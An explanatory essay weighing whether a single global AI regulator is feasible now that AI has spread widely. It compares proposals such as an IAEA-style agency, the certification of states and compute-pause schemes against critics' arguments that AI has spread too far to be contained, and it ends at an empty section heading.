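# Whether a Single Global Regulator for AI Is Feasible Once AI Has Spread Widely

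## What regulating AI globally would mean

No single international body regulates artificial intelligence (AI). National governments and the European Union make the laws that bind the companies building and selling it, while various international forums publish principles, codes of conduct and scientific reports. Since 2023, company heads, scholars and governments have proposed creating one organisation with authority over AI worldwide. The idea became famous in the spring of that year, when three founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, called for an international body to oversee "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics answer that AI has already spread too far for any such body to contain.

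The two camps often use the same terms to mean different things. People use "global governance" for both a panel that writes reports and an inspectorate that could shut down a data centre. They say that AI has "spread" both when a student uses ChatGPT and when another company learns to build a comparable system.

### From publishing reports to punishing breaches

Scholars of regulation describe most regulatory systems as having roughly three parts: a rule, a way to find out whether people follow it, and a way to change the behaviour of those who do not. For a speed limit, these are the posted limit, a camera and a fine. An international body can have any one of these parts without the others, and most have only one or two.

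In its weak form, global regulation would mean a body that publishes assessments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. The UN General Assembly created a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. When the UN (2026) released the Panel's Preliminary Report on 1 July, it relayed the Panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Governments that disagree can ignore the warning. Neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum established by the same General Assembly resolution, binds anyone, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes both as "soft".

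A body with somewhat more power sets standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telephone and data networks. The legal scholar Jianyun Huang notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that such organisations can make recommendations but cannot compel states to follow them. The recommendations gain force when states write them into national law.

Checking whether anyone follows the standards is a separate power, and the checks can be more or less intrusive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, as the least intrusive. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) goes further, with auditors who check whether governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive version, inspectors would detect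 and enter large data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. The paper adds that states may be harder to persuade to accept more intrusive monitoring.

Licensing goes further because it requires a company to get permission before it acts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which national regulators approve the largest training runs in advance, and an international agency's auditors might eventually enter the data centres. A state could therefore keep its power to license while sharing inspection with the agency.

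The last part of regulation is punishment, such as fines, exclusion from a market, or the loss of a licence or voting rights. International organisations seldom penalise companies directly. More often they report a breach and leave the response to their members.

A *global regulator*, as used here, is one international body that sets binding rules for many states, checks compliance and acts on breaches. Scientific panels and standards forums do not meet this definition, and an inspectorate whose findings have no consequences meets it only partly at best. A regulator does not need licensing, since speed limits work without it, but licensing gives a regulator unusual leverage. An institution's title often does not show what powers it has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted nine dedicated AI regulators and found that five, including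 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Among the bodies that evaluate AI models, only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* of December 2023 estimated that scientific assessment would take six to twelve months to set up, standard setting one to two years, and enforcement or verification (confirming that others are keeping the rules) three years. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend an agency with the stronger of these powers. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It left open the possibility of creating one if the risks become "more serious, and more concentrated".

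### How international law binds states

An international body has only the powers that states give it, usually by treaty. A government negotiates and signs the text, then ratifies it through its own constitutional procedure, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Many treaties also let members withdraw, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with three months' notice. Because treaties generally place duties on states, a rule about training AI applies to a company only when the company's government turns it into domestic law.

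There is no world police force to enforce global AI rules. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the decision. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the IAEA works by the consent of its signatories and has no enforcement authority of its own, and an AI agency on the same model would face similar limits. States can apply pressure in other ways, such as refusing to trade with a country that breaks the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that enforcement remains difficult in times of geopolitical tension, when it would matter most.

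The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judges that treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Huang proposes starting with a framework convention, a treaty of general commitments, and adding detailed protocols as agreement grows. This makes the regime easier to join, but a state that accepts the framework can still decline a protocol that requires inspections.

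### What it takes to build a model, and to copy one

The systems at issue are general-purpose models that can write text, produce computer code and answer questions on many subjects. The core of such a model is a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. When the model is given text, a computer multiplies and adds using these weights to predict what should come next. The weights are random before training, so the predictions are useless. During training, the developer's computers work through an enormous collection of text, compare each prediction with what actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training, called post-training, uses human ratings or automatically scored tasks to make the model more useful.

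All this takes a great deal of arithmetic. The field calls the processing power *compute* and often measures it by the total number of operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for every fragment of text. Take, for illustration, a model with 100 billion weights and a training set of 10 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A specialised AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to finish a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of them, wired together to exchange partial results at high speed, would need about 17 days. Developers therefore buy chips by the thousand and house them in large buildings for large training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds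 of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example is 200 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive or to send over a fast internet connection in about half an hour. Running the model also takes little computation, roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a server with a handful of AI chips can do it. Unlike a state that hands over enriched uranium, a developer that hands over weights still has them, and the recipient can pass on copies in the same way.

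Many leading companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one monitors its use.

According to the same report, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the moment of use, and less from making models larger. This complicates any rule based on a *training threshold*, the amount of training compute above which the rule applies, because training compute accounts for only part of what makes a system capable.

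### Three layers of diffusion

AI has spread in three layers, and they differ enormously in how many people each one includes.

AI has spread most widely through use. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts the number of people using AI at more than a billion. Most of them don't have a copy of the model they use. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT sends it to a company's servers, where the company can log it, refuse it or close the account. A very small number of companies can serve a billion users this way, so a regulator with authority over those companies would also have influence over their users.

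Regulating possession is different because the holder has the model's weights. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models around mid-2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Many are altered copies of others, so the number overstates the variety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* places advanced open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

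The narrowest layer is production, the ability to train a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest capability at the time. The UN's scientific panel found that this ability is extremely concentrated. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems, as The Next Web reported in *UN's first global AI science panel warns…* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the few firms that train at this level. The fact that AI has a billion users is not evidence that even a hundred companies could do the same.

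### Containing a capability and regulating its holders

*Containment* means keeping a capability from anyone not authorised to have it, as governments try to do with weapons-grade uranium. A technology can be regulated without being contained, even when it is widespread. Governments do not try to contain cars, but they license drivers, inspect vehicles and require insurance.

The claim that AI has spread too far to regulate is therefore strongest as an objection to containment. Once a model's weights are public, no agency can contain it. But a government can still forbid hospitals from using the model to diagnose patients until it has been tested, or hold banks liable when they use it to refuse loans.

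Such rules work on holders whom the authorities can find and who have something to lose, which excludes a criminal group running a downloaded model on its own server. If the worst that group can do is send more convincing fraudulent emails, ordinary policing may be enough. If the model could help it make a biological weapon, compliance by other holders, such as hospitals, offers little protection, and the model needed to be contained. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI cites a precedent from biology for making this distinction within a single field. In 1975, limits on gene-splicing research tied the required level of containment to the estimated risk and essentially prohibited certain high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment, while other research continued.

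### One regulator of what?

Whether a single global regulator is feasible depends on what it would regulate, and the proposals differ widely on this.

The broadest form of global regulation would put all AI under one authority. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals, includes a design by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury for a body that could make binding decisions on the development, deployment and use of generative AI, and even halt its use. The Carnegie Endowment sees AI as too broad for a single regulator. It likens AI to electricity and argues that a technology used in medicine, aviation and banking needs different standards in each, from institutions that know the field. It expects a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. The UN's advisers wrote in 2023 that the organisation neither could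 nor should try to become the "sole arbiter" of AI governance.

A narrower regulator would govern only frontier training and leave everyday uses to national law. Ho and colleagues favour a focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, while conceding that the boundary is hard to draw and keeps moving. They cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that an agreement must control all capacity sufficient to break it, wherever that capacity is. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, more actors have enough, until the policy reaches what they call its "enforcement breaking point". A frontier regulator would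 have to keep lowering its threshold and cover more and more companies, or stop covering capabilities that were once at the frontier.

The third possibility is a short list of prohibitions, or "red lines", that apply to everyone, however much computing power they have. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. States could forbid the same few things, as many do with human cloning, even if they disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy. But violations would be hard to detect. After comparing national rules, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* concludes that absolute prohibitions are the strongest rules in form, but that authorities are least likely to detect breaches of them. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a building to house them, whereas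 a forbidden use may need only a downloaded model and a private server.

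## Designs for a global AI body

### From OpenAI's proposal to the UN

In a short OpenAI post of 22 May 2023, *Governance of Superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. This international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would stay free of licences and audits, and individual countries would decide what an AI may say. The post left out who would create the authority, how states would vote in it and what would happen to a company that refused its inspectors entry.

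Other companies, academics, governments, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up the comparison during 2023. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the criticism began before anyone had developed it into a substantive proposal.

Altman called for such a body again in New Delhi in February 2026. In May OpenAI supported a body that the United States would lead and China would join, an arrangement Beijing has obvious reasons to resist. The 2023 post had left open who would be in charge.

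In September, Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported the proposal by A-Baki, an Ecuadorean-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AFP story, she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on the technology's future and conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem. She named no new agency and did not specify whether the nuclear comparison meant a treaty between the leading powers, a ban on everyone else, inspections, or all of these.

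Guterres was a little more specific in November, a few weeks before the end of his term. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted safeguards within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework needed common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for verifying risks, and "credible and independent oversight", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That description could fit either an inspectorate or a committee of experts, and the more detailed designs come from researchers.

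### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments. Under this scheme, called *jurisdictional certification*, the IAIO would examine whether the country where a company operates has written the international standards into its law and can enforce them. Each government would license and police its own companies, so the IAIO would not license OpenAI or Google itself. The scheme borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

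The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover each model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, and the developer would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to the national regulator before training begins. The second would cover companies that train such models, and would depend on their security and past conduct. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

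The thresholds are consistent with each other. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which a model needs a licence, so a smaller data centre would need longer. But the numbers date quickly, and a year later Belfield described 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times more, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure as training became more efficient.

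The main reason for certifying states is secrecy. Inspectors who know enough to judge whether a frontier model is safe may also learn how to build one, and governments with leading companies will not want foreign officials to learn this. If national regulators inspect the companies, most of that knowledge stays within the country. A country too small to maintain its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own courts and ministries would impose any penalties.

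The scheme covers only civilian AI and exempts whatever a state builds under its direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues think military arms control is desirable but would take longer, and they hope experience with civilian rules will help. The exemption is large, however, because a government that disliked the standards could move a project into its defence ministry.

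Enforcement would rely on *chokepoints*, which are scarce inputs or markets that a few actors control and can use to impose rules on everyone else. Members would refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states or to import products whose supply chains include AI from those states.

### A state that fails its audit

Calmark is an imaginary country with a small but growing AI industry. Its law requires licences for large data centres, and an office of six people enforces it. The IAIO's auditors find the law satisfactory, but they also find that a data centre with 4,000 chips has rented capacity to an unlicensed developer for most of a year without the office noticing. The IAIO refuses to certify Calmark. It cannot fine or close the data centre, and the only consequence for anyone in Calmark so far is embarrassment.

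Then the members' own laws take effect. The countries that produce advanced chips have made certification a condition of export, so new shipments stop. The 4,000 chips already in Calmark keep working, but they become less competitive with each new generation, which is why Belfield thinks countries would gain little from stockpiling chips.

Calmark's companies lose customers as well. The developer can no longer sell its model in member states. A carmaker in a certified country would put its own exports at risk by building the model into a driver-assistance system, so it finds another supplier.

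In the looser version of the scheme, a neighbouring state may keep trading with a violator. In the stricter version, each member must write the trade bans into domestic law to be certified, so a neighbour that refused would also lose its access to chips and markets. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem of international sanctions. Normally, states have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. Here, punishment is the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it.

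Calmark could complain to the World Trade Organization, whose panels consider how important the protected interest is, how much the bans help protect it, how severely they restrict trade and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think the panels would probably uphold the bans if they do reduce the risks. Calmark could instead fine the data centre, hire more inspectors or invite the IAIO to monitor its companies, and then apply again.

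The scheme works on Calmark because Calmark needs things that other countries have. It works less well on software, which Trager and colleagues admit is harder to control than physical goods. If the unlicensed developer publishes its model's weights, people in member states can download them regardless of what customs officials do. The scheme also works badly on the largest states. Members could hardly cut the United States off from chips that American companies design, and the stricter version could break down if even a few key markets left.

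Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure changes laws. Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. They add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess, so the figures are much better evidence of compliance than of less crime. An AI certificate could have the same weakness, because Calmark might learn to pass its audits faster than it learns to supervise its companies.

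### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wants an agency closer to the IAEA, one that would monitor companies and facilities as well as governments. He presents it as one of four institutions, all of which depend on control of advanced chips.

Domestic regulation comes first. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval both to train a model and to release it. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. A government could halt an unauthorised run, penalise those responsible and stop the company from acquiring more chips.

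The International AI Agency would align these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would spread the technology's benefits as well as guard against its dangers, which gives countries without frontier companies a reason to join. Belfield expects it to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would test new models and compare methods, and governments would turn the shared methods into standards at international summits. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published what they promised to. Its staff might enter data centres only much later, and even then they could limit themselves to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering with the monitoring features, without learning what the company was training.

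The agency would have little leverage, so Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's standards. A country that lost its supply could regain it by complying. The registry behind the agreement could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so phones, laptops and most servers would be unaffected.

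The remaining institution is a joint developer, through which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training in heavily secured facilities. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and safer than leaving it to large technology companies or to one state. It would also change the regulator's task, because the governments that set the rules would have a stake in the project being inspected.

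Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, because of general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls, and Western fears of espionage. China is one of the two countries that hold most of the world's frontier compute. An agency without it would be strong and could use chips to put pressure on outsiders, but it would not be a global regulator. OpenAI's proposal of May 2026 asks for an agency that includes China, which Belfield thought improbable.

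Belfield also replies to three criticisms of the IAEA model. One is that governments agreed about the dangers of nuclear technology in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He answers that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will show how serious the threat is. This is his weakest reply. He cites an American executive order that set a reporting threshold as part of the emerging consensus, but by 2025 advocates of compute limits were calling it the "former" order. Governments may also agree on what a test shows a model can do and still disagree about how to respond. One state could conclude that nobody should build such a model, and another that it should build one first.

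Other critics object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or seal. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of its training. If the trend in compute continued, he wrote, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. It would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. A training run that size would be hard to hide. The reply is convincing for the training of frontier models, but it does not apply to the file of weights that training produces.

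Belfield's proposal also assumes, as he openly states, that progress will continue to depend mainly on larger training runs. He says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites. The shift towards post-training and using more computing power when models are run has already weakened part of this assumption, but those methods also need chips, so controlling chips would still matter.

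The last criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance. Even if he is right, the agency had decades to become successful. Its model inspection agreement dates only from the early 1970s, by his count thirteen years after the agency's founding.

### A pause button for computing power

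The designs described so far allow frontier training under supervision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out what stopping such training would require. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a ceiling on training compute that would apply to every developer in the world, however responsible. One author works with the campaign group PauseAI, and most of the report's mechanisms come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI.

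In this design, the chips themselves largely enforce the compute ceiling. Under *offline licensing*, each AI chip has a budget of operations, which firmware or a tamper-resistant component counts. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows severely until its owner obtains a new licence from a regulator. The licence can be delivered on a physical device, so the method works even in a data centre with no internet connection. To pause AI training, the regulator would refuse to renew licences.

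Some arithmetic shows what such a licence can and cannot do. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would use up a budget of 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. Ten thousand such chips would have a combined budget of

10⁴ × 10²¹ = 10²⁵ operations,

which happens to be a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible initial ceiling. A hundred thousand chips with the same budgets could perform ten times as much before any of them stopped. The regulator therefore has to know how many chips a developer has in one place, or has linked together, and cannot rely on the counter in each chip.

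This is why the design also calls for tracking. Chipmakers would report how many advanced chips they produce and who buys them, and each chip would have an identifier and a record of its owners. Cloud companies would verify the identity and purpose of anyone who rents large amounts of compute, as banks do with new customers. Governments could also set production quotas, as the United States does for controlled drugs. Another mechanism, *model locking*, would encrypt the weights during training so that running the finished model outside approved hardware would require a key from an oversight body.

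An international body would coordinate national laws that bind chipmakers, data centres, cloud companies and their customers. Inspectors would check data centres, factories and shipping records. After a breach, the hardware might shut down automatically. Regulators could then seize chips, impose fines, withdraw licences, or cut a company or country off from the machines and software needed to make more chips.

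Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that firmware licences could be ready within a year, but that well-funded opponents might break them. They estimate that tamper-proof versions would need several years of research. Another mechanism would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster. Google DeepMind has since trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such limits to lose their value.

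Like any training threshold, the ceiling would have to come down as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it whenever a model matches earlier performance with fewer operations. They describe their aim as showing what a pause would require, and do not assume that governments are willing to do any of this.

### One body or several

All these designs give one organisation at least the power to set standards. The Carnegie Endowment's paper on a regime complex, by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, argues against this for AI as a whole. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp had earlier used the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They concluded that a well-designed central body could help if it dealt with a coherent set of issues,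 but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation.

The need for consistency favours a single global body when one product falls under many sets of rules. A frontier model, for example, is the same in Paris and Nairobi. Belfield notes that companies will not want to give slightly different information to a dozen regulators, let alone carry out separate training runs to satisfy them. This argument is weaker for the uses of a model, where Klein and Patrick want separate standards for each field.

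With several bodies, states can also take a question to whichever one suits them, a practice known as *forum shopping*. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved the negotiation of patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property organisation into trade talks, where they had more leverage, and secured a stricter agreement in 1994. A single AI regulator would make this harder. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp observe that forum shopping can be beneficial. The history of patents supports this, since developing countries later took the question of patents on medicines to the World Health Organization, where they found more sympathy. Countries that were outvoted in a single AI body would not have that option.

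A single organisation could respond to change faster or more slowly than several separate ones. It can change a standard for everybody at once, whereas separate bodies must each negotiate the change. But its members have to agree first, and the stricter its rules, the fewer states will join. Cihon, Maas and Kemp count slowness among the main dangers of centralisation. The usual remedy is to delegate. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. States that trust each other as much as EU members do can accept this, but the United States and China seem less likely to let international officials decide how large their companies' next models may be.

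Delegation also makes it more important who influences the officials. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of companies hold most of the expertise needed to write AI standards, and those companies would have only one regulator to influence. Several regulators would be harder to capture together, although each would have fewer experts and might be easier to capture alone. As one model of defence, Trager and colleagues mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. States can capture an institution too. Powerful states often demand permanent seats or weighted votes and may refuse to join without them, so including them could require accepting some inequality.

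The strongest reason for keeping more than one body is that a single regulator's failure could affect every country. If it set the threshold too high, the threshold would be too high everywhere, and if it kept a central file on the world's frontier models, one successful intrusion would expose all of them. The American aviation authority runs its own assessments of other countries' safety oversight alongside ICAO's, and Trager and colleagues suggest that states with advanced AI companies might do the same. Two inspectorates cost more than one and will sometimes disagree, but governments can at least use a disagreement to decide where to look for errors.

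On balance, there is a good case for a single body to set the standards for frontier training and chip sales, because the actors are few and inconsistent rules would defeat the purpose. The case for one body to regulate AI as a whole is poor. Even the narrower body would do best if rivals could check its work.

### Powers and tolerance for diffusion

The designs differ in how many developers they can handle and how much they depend on control of chips. The tolerance ratings in the table are inferences from how each design works.

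| Design | Powers it needs | Diffusion it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 agency | Inspect and audit frontier projects; restrict deployment | Unlimited use, and open models below the threshold; only a few identifiable frontier developers |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Set standards and audit governments; members ban trade with uncertified states | Developers in many countries, as long as those countries need members' chips or markets |
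| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Set standards, monitor companies and eventually enter data centres; members withhold chips | Unlimited use; few frontier developers, and chip production confined to cooperating states |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Track chips, limit their production and use, and stop training above a ceiling everywhere | Very little at the frontier: one developer with enough uncontrolled chips could defeat it |
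| Regime complex (Klein and Patrick) | Separate powers for separate bodies, most of them limited | The widest range of users and developers, but little ability to contain a dangerous model |

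## The argument that AI has spread too far to contain

Every design for a global regulator can tolerate only so much diffusion, and critics argue that AI has already spread further than any of them could handle. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them cheaply and send the copies anywhere.
2. Researchers publish the methods for building capable models.
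3. Companies sell the hardware, or rent it out, to ordinary customers.
4. Training a model leaves no trace that distinguishes it from other computing.
5. Therefore, no authority can find or stop a determined developer.

### Koonin's three problems

The physicist Steven Koonin makes the fullest version of this argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. He objects to attempts to control the development of more capable systems, which he says dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are trying to build. He does not object to national rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which he considers feasible and already under way.

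Koonin calls the main obstacle the verification problem, and ranks three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect dangerous work. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect. A state needs enrichment plants or reactors that satellites can see and material that inspectors can count, and a test shows up on seismometers and in air samples. Biological weapons are harder. A good laboratory may be enough to make one, but companies that synthesise DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, large trials need animals or people, and a government that vaccinates its population against an obscure disease may be preparing to release it. AI is the hardest because Koonin finds no comparable sign to look for. He thinks training a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers looks exactly like running a weather forecast from outside, and "a bedroom (or a bunker)" can be the laboratory. He adds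 that AI is also making biological weapons harder to detect, because it can help design sequences that screening databases don't recognise.

His second obstacle is self-interest. Governments signed climate agreements at Kyoto and Paris, then missed or revised their targets once the costs became clear. They would be more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty because AI also brings military power. Democracies with open research would visibly comply while authoritarian states could ignore the rules in secret, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

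The remaining obstacle is AI's usefulness. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but limiting AI development could deny them better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Koonin doubts that any government could hold out for long against the doctors, farmers and programmers who would benefit from AI.

Only the verification problem depends much on how widely AI has spread. Even if just two companies could train a frontier model, states would still have reasons to cheat and voters would still want new medicines. These incentives are serious reasons to doubt that governments will agree to a global regulator, but they are not evidence that AI has spread too far for one to work.

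Koonin wants governments to shape AI development instead of trying to prevent it. American frontier companies would keep confidential records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and a government body could read them and require changes. The government would protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, secure model weights, fund research into how models work internally, and keep the United States at the frontier. It would seek only narrow international agreements, such as ones against AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems.

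This programme fits poorly with his premises. A country can lead only in something that others cannot easily copy, and securing model weights makes sense only if containment sometimes works. His narrow agreements would also ban particular uses, which are harder to detect than large training runs.

Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. He calls verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible, citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users, and the ease with which people can build AI into other systems. For a regulator of frontier training, secrecy matters a great deal and the number of users matters little. But secrecy is a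 problem with a few guarded projects, which is almost the opposite of AI having spread to everyone.

### What is true of each layer

The premise about copying is true of possession of a model. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the problem begins before publication, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and a developer could secretly keep one. A state that deleted a dangerous model might therefore have no way to prove the deletion to a rival.

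Copying is much less of a problem in the other layers. Most users of AI have no weights to copy. Nobody can recall a published model, but the next, stronger one is still on its developer's servers, where a government can demand tests before release. Because publication is irreversible, the case for acting beforehand is stronger. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) recommends a presumption against publishing frontier weights until independent evaluators have tested the model. The tests would cover versions without safeguards and versions trained further on the kind of data an adversary might use. Barnett would intervene even earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous model.

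Researchers publish the basic methods, including the transformer, the design behind current language models, so a regulator cannot rely on keeping them secret. But building a frontier model also takes thousands of chips, and companies keep some of their data and techniques to themselves. Barnett also believes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier.

On hardware, Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". Training the model he uses as an example, which has 70 billion weights, on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.9 million hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost nearly $6 million. A company or a small state could pay that, but few people could put it on a credit card, and training a frontier model costs far more. The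 company renting out the chips can also ask customers to identify themselves.

Altering a downloaded model is much cheaper than training one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, which here would cost under $60,000. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers compromised safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

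For frontier models, the argument's weakest premise is that training leaves no trace. Koonin writes that a data centre training a language model differs from others "only in degree, not in kind", but regulators often act on differences of degree, as with speed limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that an outside power meter could distinguish large training runs from other AI work, although some other loads look similar. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and an inspector would find almost no trace of a person running a downloaded model at home.

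A person working at home could plausibly alter or misuse an existing model, but not train a frontier one. The critics are therefore right about who can possess AI models but, for now, mostly wrong about who can produce frontier ones.

### Regulating without stopping everyone

Regulation can be useful even if a determined developer can always escape it. A regulator has to stop everyone only where a single evader could cause a catastrophe, and few regulators meet that standard. Zelikow and colleagues expect restrictions on open weights to reduce proliferation without preventing it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* draws a comparison with leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for which governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. Rules on AI chips could likewise begin with new chips.

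Koonin replies that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model. But a frontier company that moved would still need many chips, electricity and customers, and the designs based on chokepoints would let other countries withhold the chips and access to their customers. Publishing the model is a more effective way to avoid supervision, and a supervisor would have to restrict it in advance.

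### Could restriction make AI less safe?

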